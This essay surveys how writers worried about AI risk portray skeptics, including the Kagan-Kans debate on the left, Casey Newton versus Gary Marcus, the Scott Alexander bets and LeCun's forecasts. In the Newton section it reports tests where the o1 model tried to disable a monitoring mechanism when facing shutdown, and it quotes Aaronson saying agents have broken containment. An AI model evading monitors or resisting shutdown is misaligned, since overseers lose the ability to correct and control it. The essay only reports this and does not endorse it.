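None of this is evidence that a particular writer has misjudged skeptics. The experiments weren't about AI, and if the effect applies to this dispute, it should also affect how skeptics see "doomers". But it helps explain how a risk-concerned writer could mistakenly think that skeptics all repeat the same line about autocomplete, while knowing from experience that people on their own side disagree about timelines, treaties and how likely catastrophe is.

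### Kagan-Kans on the left

The most detailed case is Dan Kagan-Kans's essay about the left, which Transformer published in February 2026. Kagan-Kans accuses the left of having decided that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore, but he doesn't discuss AI risk skeptics as such. He is also only loosely a risk-concerned writer. He wants the left to think about treaties that might slow a race to superintelligence, but also about universal basic income and better public services, and he doesn't argue that a catastrophe is likely.

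His main evidence is a set of quotations from four magazines. The table sorts them by the five claims inside "capabilities are advancing".

| Magazine | What Kagan-Kans quotes | Claim it denies | What it grants or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nation | AI "knows" things only as a calculator knows a sum, so nobody can count on it to learn as a human would | Understanding, and perhaps any route to human level | How well AI performs |
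| The New Republic | Chatbots simply "predict" the next word and cannot "think" or "understand" | Understanding | Ability and improvement |
| The New York Review of Books | Chatbots "regurgitate and rearrange" old text and never transcend it | Part of present ability, namely originality | Improvement |
| n+1 | LLMs offer no judgment, "let alone intelligence" | Understanding | "Unrivaled pattern-processing power" |
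| n+1, on the future | The pace of improvement is already slowing and "will stall" | Continued improvement | A "dizzying" pace until then |

Most of these statements are about how an LLM works or whether it understands anything. The calculator comparison in The Nation doesn't accuse LLMs of incompetence, since calculators are extremely good at sums. The New York Review of Books comes closer to denying a present ability. Its claim is easier to test than one about understanding, because a single working program or proof that goes beyond anything in the earlier text would count against it.

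Only the forecast in n+1 is about progress. Kagan-Kans points out that it appeared in the fall of 2025, weeks before Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released Gemini 3, GPT 5.1 and Opus 4.5. Improvement didn't stall, so the forecast was wrong. But the piece called the pace so far "dizzying," so it mispredicted future progress without denying the progress already made.

The clearest denial of human-level AI in the essay comes from Will Menaker, a host of the podcast *Chapo Trap House*. When people on X were discussing advanced AI in December, he asked what would happen if China developed time travel or warp speed first. Kagan-Kans also quotes a social media post with more than 70,000 likes that said ChatGPT doesn't know things and only "autocompletes sentences".

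His comparison with climate denial works well as a criticism of one bad inference. Carbon dioxide's 0.04 percent share of the atmosphere sounds far too small to warm a planet, but its molecules absorb infrared radiation in a way that nitrogen and oxygen don't. He argues that "It just predicts the next token" has the same problem, because a trivial-sounding description of a mechanism doesn't show that its effects will be trivial.

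He then extends the comparison, writing that the right used to say man-made climate change either wasn't happening or wasn't important, and he sees the left repeating the pattern with AI. This part of the comparison is weaker because thermometers had already recorded the warming, while the eventual importance of AI is a forecast on which well-informed people disagree. Someone who accepts all the recent progress but expects its effects on society to be modest would end up in the same category as someone who thinks chatbots are a trick.

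Transformer's essay lists many exceptions. Senator Bernie Sanders warns about AI, and a strategist for Zohran Mamdani has urged every candidate to embrace an aggressive vision for regulating it. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember running for Congress on AI regulation, told Kagan-Kans that constituents come to him worried about what AI can do. The New Yorker, New York magazine and The New York Times consider a wide range of views. Matt Bruenig, who founded a left-wing think tank, doesn't hold the autocomplete view, but he understands why others distrust an industry that spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrency. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI program at Cambridge, gives another reason for distrust. Company heads say their technology might destroy the world but keep building it, so newcomers conclude that they can't really believe the warning.

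Kagan-Kans shows that prominent left-wing magazines have printed the autocomplete view, but his five quotations don't establish how often they print it. Toward the end of the essay, he writes that "if AI is fake", nothing needs to be done except to dispel the myth. This is a straw man of what he has quoted, because one of the magazines credits LLMs with unrivaled power at something and so hasn't called them fake. As a portrait of the left in general, the essay is a mild weak man, because he puts the weakest arguments at the center but tells readers who doesn't make them.

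### Replies from the left

The journalist Brian Merchant, who has written a history of the Luddites, replied within days in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. The article cites polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, successful local campaigns against data centers, and the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters, which were partly meant to stop studios from using AI against them. Merchant suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate. His evidence is a strong answer to the charge that the left is "missing out", but it doesn't settle whether the magazines are right about LLMs, since a movement can win elections and strikes with a poor understanding of the technology.

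Merchant gave his own opinion of AI in July 2026 in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, an episode of a Carnegie Endowment podcast. The host, Jon Bateman, divided critics into those who think AI is useless and those who think it is powerful and therefore a problem, much as the journalist Casey Newton had done in 2024. Merchant doubted that this division was helpful. He said that even the people who call AI useless take it seriously, because employers are using it. He said he would "definitely not" call it useless himself, and that it can write decent code, although someone still has to check the results.

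Merchant's history of the Luddites explains why he considers AI's power a secondary question. One of the machines they hated, the wide frame, let less skilled workers make stockings quickly by stitching two pieces of cloth together. The seams came apart and the stockings were worse, but they were cheap, and skilled knitters still lost their living to the machine. A tool can do this kind of damage without being very good. The description of skeptics as people who dismiss AI as autocomplete therefore doesn't fit Merchant.

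In *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, a reply to Kagan-Kans in Aftermath, Gita Jackson says that leftists like high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines but object to companies using technology to exploit people. Jackson also accuses Kagan-Kans of inventing ideas "to shadowbox with", which is close to accusing him of a hollow man. But the position he describes isn't hollow, because Jackson holds it too. Jackson writes that LLMs are "just fancy pattern-matching machines" and that doing the math billions of times doesn't make the basic process any more substantial. Jackson adds that generative AI often fails to count the Rs in "strawberry", an example that had become famous in 2024 and was already stale.

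Catherine Bracy mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans, and her account is stronger evidence because she works on the left herself. Her organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she writes that many on the left believe chatbots only trick people into thinking they are intelligent, and that anyone working in left-wing AI policy "has to admit this sentiment is widespread".

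She then says it doesn't matter politically whether the sentiment is correct, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a program that covers both what AI is now and what it could become. She thinks nobody who concedes that the technology is unimportant can build such a program. Yet her own coalition already works on the assumption that AI will have profound effects, so even her admission describes a common opinion among her colleagues, not what the movement's organizations do.

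A historian who commented on the essay suggested how the opinion and the behavior can coexist. In the humanities, the historian wrote, the main concern is that students now have a calculator before they have learned to add. The historian often hears colleagues say that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, but considers this "just cope", a way of handling an enormous problem that nobody trained them for. If that is right, some people who sound like they deny AI's capabilities are alarmed because the tools work.

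### The LessWrong posts on capability denial

On LessWrong, a forum where many risk-concerned writers discuss AI, people have used the word "denial" more directly. GPT-4 wrote most of *Capabilities Denial*, a short post, from a user's prompt. The user wanted a name for greatly understating how powerful AI systems are, and told GPT-4 that the people who do this "even" include experts on AI bias, who think the systems' weaknesses are dangerous.

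The label is a straw man when applied to bias researchers in general, because someone who finds a specific fault in a hiring program isn't claiming that the program is weak.

About two years later, another contributor wrote a longer and more cautious post about the general public rather than today's skeptics. The author worries that the public could come to deny abilities that nobody familiar with the technology disputes, and that this could harden into something like a conspiracy theory. To show how stubborn such beliefs can be, the author cites a 2024 trip to Antarctica on which several flat-earthers saw the midnight sun. Some changed their minds, but the wider community decided that the footage was a hoax and that the converts had been plants.

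The author expects dislike of AI to make people doubt its abilities. Many people assume that things they dislike have no redeeming features, so they may conclude that AI doesn't work. Companies might then keep it out of places like drive-throughs to avoid annoying customers, which would give people even less chance to see what it can do. If the public came to think AI was weak, arguments about existential risk would fail to persuade them, because nearly all assume that AI is capable.

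As evidence that this has started, the author mainly cites Reddit users who dismiss real footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated video. The author considers this pretty weak evidence, because some robot videos really are computer graphics, and because people who dismiss the footage this way are crediting AI with making convincing films, which fits poorly with denying its abilities. The author also notes that threads in which ordinary people worry about jobs or extinction are just as easy to find, and reports looking for polls on the question and finding none.

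The post doesn't misrepresent AI risk skeptics, because the author presents this as a forecast, restricts it to poorly informed members of the public and says how thin the evidence is. It would become a hollow man if somebody cited it as describing people who exist now.

In one less careful reply, a commenter attributes capability denial among educated people mainly to progressives who find talk of doom a distraction from politics and to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and expect it only to empower people. The commenter grants that many in both groups don't fit this description, and adds that the accelerationists' deepest talking points seem to come from industry figures like Yann LeCun.

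The commenter counts it as denial to reject that superintelligence is "possible or imminent", but these are very different claims. LeCun accepts that superintelligence is possible and rejects only the claim that it is imminent. He disagrees about timing, so calling him a source of capability denial is a straw man.

Another commenter applied the comparison with conspiracy theorists to the risk-concerned community instead. They wrote that this community looks like the flat-earthers to outsiders, because it is small, holds an extreme belief, and spends its time collecting evidence for it. That description would also be unfair to many risk-concerned writers.

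### Russell's deniers and Bengio's list

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, begins his survey of objections in *Human Compatible* (2019) with "denial". He means denying that there is a problem, which is broader than denying that AI is capable. He separately discusses people who deflect, accepting the problem but arguing against doing anything about it, and people who propose a quick fix, such as switching the machine off.

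The objections that Russell classes as denial have little in common. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. People who argue this accept the machine's ability but overlook the difference between one skill and general intelligence. A second comes from a panel of AI researchers convened for a long-term study at Stanford, which wrote in 2016 that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. Russell finds this startling from a field that had been pursuing human-level AI for decades. A third is Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's objection is about timing, and Russell replies that nobody would ignore an asteroid due to hit Earth in 50 years until the last minute.

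Only the Stanford panel denied that superhuman AI would arrive, and its report was largely about how much AI would change city life by 2030. Russell's label "denial" is accurate as long as readers remember what he meant by it. He responds to statements by identifiable people, and he discusses skeptics' arguments about controllability elsewhere in the chapter. The calculator argument is very weak, but he doesn't present it as skeptics' best argument. The risk is that someone will borrow "denial" from Russell and use it to mean that skeptics haven't noticed any progress.

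Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, avoids the problem by giving each argument its own answer. Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, responds to people who believe that:

- human-level AI and superintelligence are impossible or far off;
- such systems will be benevolent by nature;
- companies' self-regulation and existing laws are enough;
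- talk of long-term risk distracts from present human rights problems;
- competition between countries makes research on capabilities the priority;
- international treaties are impractical;
- making advanced AI open source is the solution;
- worrying about existential risk is a form of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides everything else.

Only the first of these arguments is about capabilities. The benevolence argument is about an AI's goals, while the arguments about self-regulation and open source are mostly about whether problems would be corrected. The fourth is a typical argument about present harms. Someone could think treaties are impractical and still be terrified of AI. Bengio cites evidence of rapid progress in his replies, but it bears most directly on the first argument. A person who thinks superintelligence will be kind, for example, has no reason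 to be reassured or alarmed by learning that it will arrive early.

Bengio had also spent the previous year in public debates, many of them with LeCun, whom he calls a friend with very different views on some of these issues. These debates may be why his list is so varied, since it's hard to keep believing that all skeptics say the same thing after arguing with one of them that often. But the research on men and women suggests that contact alone doesn't reliably correct this belief.

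### Mounk's "AI denialists"

The label is also popular with people who aren't mainly worried about catastrophe. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk mentions that AI could make humanity obsolete, but nearly all of the essay is about AI's economic and social importance. He describes press coverage rather than AI risk skeptics, and complains that respectable publications won't recognize a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. His most extreme example is a New Yorker essay in which Jia Tolentino calls AI "frankly gross" and acknowledges that she has never used ChatGPT.

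Mounk distinguishes articles that dismiss AI as incompetent from those that call it a stochastic parrot and those that argue its effect on the economy won't be large. He is right to call the first kind denial, because it rejects what AI can already do. The stochastic parrot articles are about whether AI understands, and Mounk replies that it can transform the world without understanding.

The last of Mounk's three categories, which treats the economic argument as denial, is a straw man. Mounk himself concedes that AI has not yet caused mass disruption of office work or the promised rise in productivity. He explains the delay with the example of medicine, where he says AI matches the best doctors at many key tasks but regulation and professional self-interest have kept practice much the same. Skeptics who accept rapid progress and expect slow effects give a similar explanation. They agree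 with Mounk about what the systems can do but disagree about how long such barriers will last.

A Big Think essay, *The rise of AI denialism*, is by a more clearly risk-concerned writer, who has warned about superintelligence for well over a decade. The writer thinks the public has latched on to a story that AI is stalling and its output is "slop". Many people do say this, and it is capability denial in the strict sense. But the writer also diagnoses these people, saying that society has entered the first stage of grief over the prospect that humans will no longer be the most intelligent beings around.

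Some people may be grieving, but a diagnosis of grief fits anyone who doubts the pace of progress, including someone with good evidence, and it gives the reader a reason not to look at that evidence. In Aikin and Casey's terms, it suggests that the other side isn't competent to take part. The historian's remark about "cope" uses the same idea better, because it concerns colleagues whose situation the historian knows.

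### The defense that many people do say it

Risk-concerned writers can reasonably answer the charge of unfairness by pointing to people who hold the dismissive view. Bracy finds it throughout her own movement, Jackson defends it in print, and tens of thousands of people liked the post about autocompleted sentences. In a reply to the longer LessWrong post, a volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, described talking to college students and strangers on the street. The objection the volunteer hears most often is that AI won't be very powerful, followed by the objection that nobody can do anything about it.

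This is one activist's impression, and people who stop to talk to a campaigner aren't a random sample. "Won't be very powerful" is a prediction, so some of these people may know what current systems can do. But the volunteer has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and a campaigner with thirty seconds to talk to someone on a sidewalk should answer the objection people actually raise, which is unlikely to involve Carlsmith's premises.

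Aikin and Casey think people may legitimately refute a weak argument that has many adherents. A writer can therefore say "a common objection is that AI isn't really improving" and refute it, but this doesn't justify writing "skeptics think AI isn't really improving" or treating the refutation as enough to establish existential risk. The PauseAI volunteer would still have to persuade the students about goals, control and correction. Another person on LessWrong could sometimes persuade a doubtful friend by letting them try a coding agent, but found that a disturbing number of the friends who came to believe in human-level AI then failed to think through what building it would mean.

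Popularity is also the wrong measure for some purposes. A politician deciding whether to fund safety research needs to hear the best arguments on each side, even if only a few hundred people have made them. For that reader, an article that rebuts a common lay opinion but leaves out LeCun's arguments is attacking a weak man.

People who defend skeptics can make the opposite mistake and replace a bad argument with a better one that its author never made. Aikin and Casey call this an iron man. In one of their examples, Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in Congress, told a journalist that Ronald Reagan never raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing for the much more plausible claim that taxes were lower overall when Reagan left office, which made the journalist look dishonest even though she had her facts right. A defender who answered Kagan-Kans by saying that serious critics accept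 AI's progress would be doing the same for Jackson, who had just insisted that an LLM is as simple as it sounds.

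## Gary Marcus, who doubts language models and worries about AI

In December 2024, Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, divided AI critics into two kinds. Unlike the writers who describe "the left" or "deniers", he named a main example, Gary Marcus, who replied the next day. Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University who sold a machine learning company to Uber in 2016. He doubts that LLMs will lead to human-level AI, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), but he also thinks AI is dangerous. Newton's division doesn't account for people who hold both views.

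### Newton's two camps

Newton had just been to a conference in Berkeley on the biggest questions about AI. He came away thinking that critics outside the field, who post on social networks and in newsletters, believe AI "is fake and sucks", while critics who build or study the systems believe it is "real and dangerous". Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* assigns these beliefs to the first camp:

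- LLMs can't become superintelligent, because they predict text and don't understand concepts as people do.
- Making them larger, with more data and computing power, has begun to bring diminishing returns.
- These limits are permanent.
- Silicon Valley will probably never recoup its investment, because the products will never be good enough for most people to pay for.
- Superintelligence is therefore unlikely to arrive any time soon, if ever, and LLMs will go the way of NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market had collapsed.

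None of the beliefs on this list is that AI is fake. The first combines the autocomplete view with a claim about where LLMs can lead. The second, that returns are diminishing, implies that the models are still improving. The fourth is mostly about money, and a technology can work well and still ruin its investors. Bateman, interviewing a financial critic for Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, distinguished that kind of critic from technological ones like Marcus. Only the last belief is about AI built by any method, and it doesn't follow from the others, which are all about LLMs.

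Newton wrote that he had come to associate this view with Marcus. A few sentences later he admitted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but complained that Marcus's arguments lend academic credentials to people who do. He also quoted an email in which Marcus told him that AI "WILL DEFINITELY improve". Marcus added that generative AI might not, and that if it did, the reason would probably be something other than more data and computing power. Newton's description is therefore a straw man, although an attentive reader could correct it from the same article.

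Newton mainly worried that people who expect the bubble to pop would ignore harms that grow as the systems improve. He cited Amazon's security chief, who said that attempted attacks on the company rose from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. He also cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, which tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5 percent of runs where the test suggested it would be shut down. His argument is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to disappear.

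In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus wrote that he always says AGI will come, "just not soon", and that LLMs will survive as one tool among many. He called LLMs "wildly overrated" but acknowledged that programmers use them a lot. He objected most to the assumption that a stupid or overrated AI can't be dangerous. A system that is blind to facts is well suited to producing propaganda, and one that makes things up could end up choosing targets for a weapon. Such systems are dangerous partly because they are bad at their jobs. Marcus had held this view since before ChatGPT. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said AI's technical inadequacies "are causing a lot of social problems right now".

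He also worries about AI that works. Marcus would bet heavily that returns on LLMs are diminishing, but he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He thinks even a 5 percent chance that he is wrong is reason enough to prepare immediately. He also wants a global treaty, and says treaties tend to take a decade. If progress slows for five years, as he has often speculated, and then picks up, a treaty begun today would arrive five years late. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives a reason to expect an even shorter slowdown: if scaling started to peter out, the big AI companies would find it more attractive to search for a new approach.

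### The hype cycle

Newton's best evidence against Marcus came from Scott Alexander. In *My Bet*, a June 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive AI and somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model then does the tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

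Alexander tested this on examples Marcus had published. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds a third, and GPT-2 had put the total at five. In another, someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and the original GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It got five to seven of GPT-2's nine failures right, depending on how strictly one graded, and four and a half of the original GPT-3's six.

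Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that fixing an example is different from fixing a class of errors. Once he publishes a prompt, it may end up in the next model's training data. A model can then answer that question correctly and still fail others that require the same kind of reasoning. He agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but saw no sign that they had acquired the internal model of how the world works that he thought they lacked.

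Alexander had tried to guard against this by also testing similar examples of his own. But Ernest Davis, who wrote the GPT-3 critique with Marcus, found that Alexander had retested only the questions that the older model got wrong. This can make a model seem to improve when nothing has changed. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly, it will fail about ten, then get about five of those right on a retest. Davis ran the full set of questions from the GPT-3 critique and found a smaller improvement, with some answers getting worse. By 2023, though, GPT-4 got all of Marcus's prompts right, according to Platformer, and luck doesn't explain that result.

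Marcus and Alexander never settled what would count as fixing a class of errors. Marcus offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find some. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he explained why he didn't think this mattered. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. He argued that nobody concludes from a child's mistakes that she lacks some part of the brain that adults have. GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better, so Alexander didn't see how its failures could show that a larger model would fail.

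He was nearly undecided about whether scaling would be enough, and added that the answer might not matter for safety. His example was an AI that kills humanity, which alien archaeologists later conclude was only matching patterns from the careers of Caesar and Alexander the Great.

The share of new, unpublished questions that a model gets wrong would be more informative than a few failures, which are too easy to find, or a published list, which is too easy to pass. If that share fell from 40 percent to 5, Marcus could still find new failures every day, and Alexander could still say that the problem was going away.

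### How their forecasts have fared

Alexander also had a bet with one of his readers, who thought that AI couldn't draw complicated scenes correctly without a real understanding of language. The test was five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick. In June 2022 the best image model got none right, and tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander declared victory with a new model that September, but outside graders gave it one out of five. By January 2024 the best score was two. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o got all five in June 2025, each on the first try.

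In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered such scenes. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a failure, in a prompt that asked for one fox with a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key. Marcus predicted that failures like these would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

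Several of his other forecasts have failed. In 2020 he called GPT-2 a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches, and within months GPT-3 showed that the existing approach could still improve a great deal. He said in 2023 that generative AI might collapse before long, "at least at current valuations", and a year later that it "will soon flame out", but it has done neither. He admits in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that AI beat Winograd schemas sooner than he expected. These are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, as in "the piano didn't fit through the door because it was too wide". In February 2025 a LessWrong post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, accused him of citing failures already overcome by reasoning models, which are LLMs that have had extra reinforcement learning and can check their own work before answering.

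In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone wouldn't solve hallucinations and reasoning. Reasoning models also support that claim, because developers did need something more, though they added it to LLMs instead of replacing them. Another commenter pointed out that Marcus had once offered his GPT-2 examples as signs that such a model couldn't reason adequately, and that models now handle all of them. Marcus can also point to his 2022 warning that chatbots would be linked to deaths such as suicides, which he says began to happen the next year.

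The argument about classes of errors has become harder to defend in 2026. In September OpenAI published a solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents couldn't have memorized the proof, as a model can memorize the answer to a puzzle about trophies, because nobody had written it before.

The programmer Jay Kruer (2026) makes a narrower version of the argument in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*. Kruer says that models do well only on tasks close to those they trained on, and that small changes to such a task can make them fail outright or cheat. Kruer considers Navier–Stokes the best possible case for AI agents, because the theorem defines exactly what counts as success and a program called Lean can check the proof. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more work than doing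 the job. Kruer also argues that models lack real autonomy because software firms still employ mediocre engineers. This evidence is weaker, since firms might keep those engineers for a while even if models could replace them.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has lost patience with critics who say "wake me up when AI does" the next thing, then find a new reason to be unimpressed when it does. Marcus and Kruer can reply that they have always objected to the same thing, unreliability on unfamiliar tasks. But in six years they have retreated a long way, from Marcus illustrating that unreliability with cookies on plates to Kruer having to look for it in jobs that nobody can specify precisely.

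### Other replies to Newton

Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, answered Newton with a list of nine groups. Riley, who writes about AI and education, asked of each whether its members think AI is fake or that it sucks:

| Group | Example | Fake, or sucks? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell | No |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko | No |
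| Critics of AI art and literature | Ted Chiang | No |
| Critics of AI in education | Audrey Watters | No |
| Scholars of technology and oppression | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | No |
| "Neo-Luddites" | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | "Kind of" |
| Skeptics of AI doom | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | No |
| Technical skeptics | Simon Willison | No |
| Gary Marcus | Himself | Fits several groups |

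Riley had pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, and Newton named only Zitron and *Pivot to AI*. Both belong to the one group that Riley thinks roughly fits the description. Newton's first camp therefore isn't a hollow man, but he treated one group's opinion as the whole movement's.

Riley's answers are his own impressions, and he calls Marcus a friend. Willison (2024), in *11th December 2024*, thought his own placement sounded right, but two other placements now look doubtful. Bender has since called AI a parlor trick, which is close to calling it fake, and Merchant, one of the "neo-Luddites", has said he would definitely not call it useless. Riley also says that Marcus has explicitly played down the risk of AI doom while stressing present harms. Marcus may therefore count as an AI risk skeptic on extinction, even though he wants a treaty in case he is wrong.

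David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, explains in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* how a technology can be dangerous because it doesn't work. He distinguishes two ways for a technology to go wrong. It can work as intended, but on such a scale that the results surprise everyone, or institutions can come to depend on it while its flaws remain. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. Early coverage focused on whether it would invade people's privacy. Years later an audit found that it was wasting New York officers' time, and Karpf says its errors also led police to harass Black residents. The errors did this harm because police were relying on the system.

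Karpf concedes more to Newton than Marcus does. He accepts that GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3, and that skeptics can seem to keep finding new things AI can't do while "refusing to admit the pace of improvement". But he points out that enthusiasts make bad forecasts too. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf gives people less leeway for mistaken predictions when they have more money and power behind them. That is a sensible way to hold companies to account, but it doesn't help predict what the next model will do. His worry also doesn't depend on AI's flaws persisting, because a system that overcomes them can still go wrong in the first way.

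The journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. was harsher, calling the division "at best useless" in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024) because it ignores who pays for AI, who profits and whom it harms. He suspects that Newton would overlook deepfakes and assassination drones as long as hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. This is unfair to Newton, whose article discussed cyberattacks and models that resist oversight. But Ongweso is right that the number of users, one of Newton's main arguments that AI is "real", is weak evidence that AI does them any good.

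### Two questions, four answers

Stiefel points out in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk* that Newton's underlying mistake was to put skepticism and danger at opposite ends of a single scale. They are separate questions, and answering yes or no to each gives four possible positions. In this grid, the rows show whether AI will ever reach human level by any route, and the columns show whether it poses serious danger of any kind, including harm already being done.

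| | Sees serious danger | Sees little danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects human-level AI** | Scott Aaronson, Gary Marcus | Yann LeCun |
| **Doubts human-level AI** | Paris Marx | Freddie deBoer |

Aaronson writes that twenty years ago he would have said to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems, and that both have now happened. LeCun expects human-level AI but thinks people can control it. Marx, a technology critic, calls AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream" in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*. Marx specifically disagrees with Marcus about superintelligence, but thinks AI is already hurting people. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, makes fun of everyone "waiting for the AI rapture to arrive". He is the least certain case, because he could mock that expectation and still worry about smaller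 harms.

Newton's "real and dangerous" camp belongs in the top left cell. His "fake and sucks" camp belongs in the bottom right, because he accuses its members of taking comfort in their doubts. LeCun and Marx then fit neither camp. Near the end of his article, however, Newton says both camps agree that AI "could go really, really badly". If so, the "fake and sucks" camp belongs in Marx's cell instead, which leaves out deBoer as well as LeCun and makes the camp's comfort hard to explain.

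Because the rows are about AI in general, Marcus belongs with Aaronson. If they were about LLMs alone, he would move down to join Marx. Either way, he stays in the column for serious danger, and Newton's complaint about comfort doesn't apply to him.

### Marcus in late 2026

Marcus's warnings have become more frequent this autumn. On September 9, in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, he passed on concerns from Tao, a leading mathematician, and from someone who had just left Anthropic. On September 29, when technology executives met President Trump amid growing concern about models losing control, Marcus argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. A week later he warned that AI would cost lives and that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient, according to Moriarty's *AI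 expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

Marcus still doubts LLMs. At a technology conference in Dubai on December 7, he said that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack reliability and deep comprehension, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. He also compared the AI business to airlines, which have thin profit margins, and said that about 90 percent of companies investing in AI were getting no return. Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026) reports that he also called there for global regulation of AI modeled on the FDA, the American agency that decides whether a new drug is safe enough to sell.

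## Yann LeCun, who expects human-level AI and thinks it controllable

Like Marcus, LeCun expects human-level AI to come from something other than larger LLMs. But he doesn't share Marcus's wish for a treaty. He opposes slowing down and thinks people will be able to control whatever they build. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until he left in 2025. He now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up trying to build his alternative to LLMs.

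### What he has forecast since 2023

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, although not for many years. He also called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview from that year, he admitted that the performance of LLMs had surprised him, but he called them an "off-ramp" on the highway toward truly intelligent machines.

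LeCun made both forecasts in a lecture at Harvard on March 28, 2024. In his slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he wrote that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains, and that scaling up LLMs "will not take us there". He expected human-level AI to take years to decades. He viewed intelligence as a collection of many skills, and thought even humans can do only a tiny subset of all possible tasks. For that reason he answered "What is AGI?" on one slide with "There is no such thing", which sounds like a denial. A few lines later, he repeated that machines will surpass people at everything people are good at.

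Fortune (2025) reported in November that LeCun was planning a start-up and thought the technology behind it might take about a decade to mature. The following January, he warned in The New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end" by concentrating on LLMs, according to NYU (2026), where he is a professor.

His main reason for doubting LLMs is that most of what people and animals know is not verbal. The Harvard slides include a calculation. An LLM of the time learned from about 10¹³ tokens, at two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and two million optic nerve fibers carry about ten bytes per second each:

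16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is more than 50 times as much data as the LLM's 2 × 10¹³ bytes. But the comparison exaggerates the child's advantage, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and LeCun's own design works by discarding most of that detail.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun calls his alternative objective-driven AI. It has several parts:

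- *Perception* turns camera images and other input into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The *world model* predicts what state would follow from a given action.
- The *cost module* scores each state with a single number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. One part of it is fixed. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate future costs.
- The *actor* is the planner. It searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.
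- *Short-term memory* stores states and their costs, and a *configurator* adjusts the other parts to the task.

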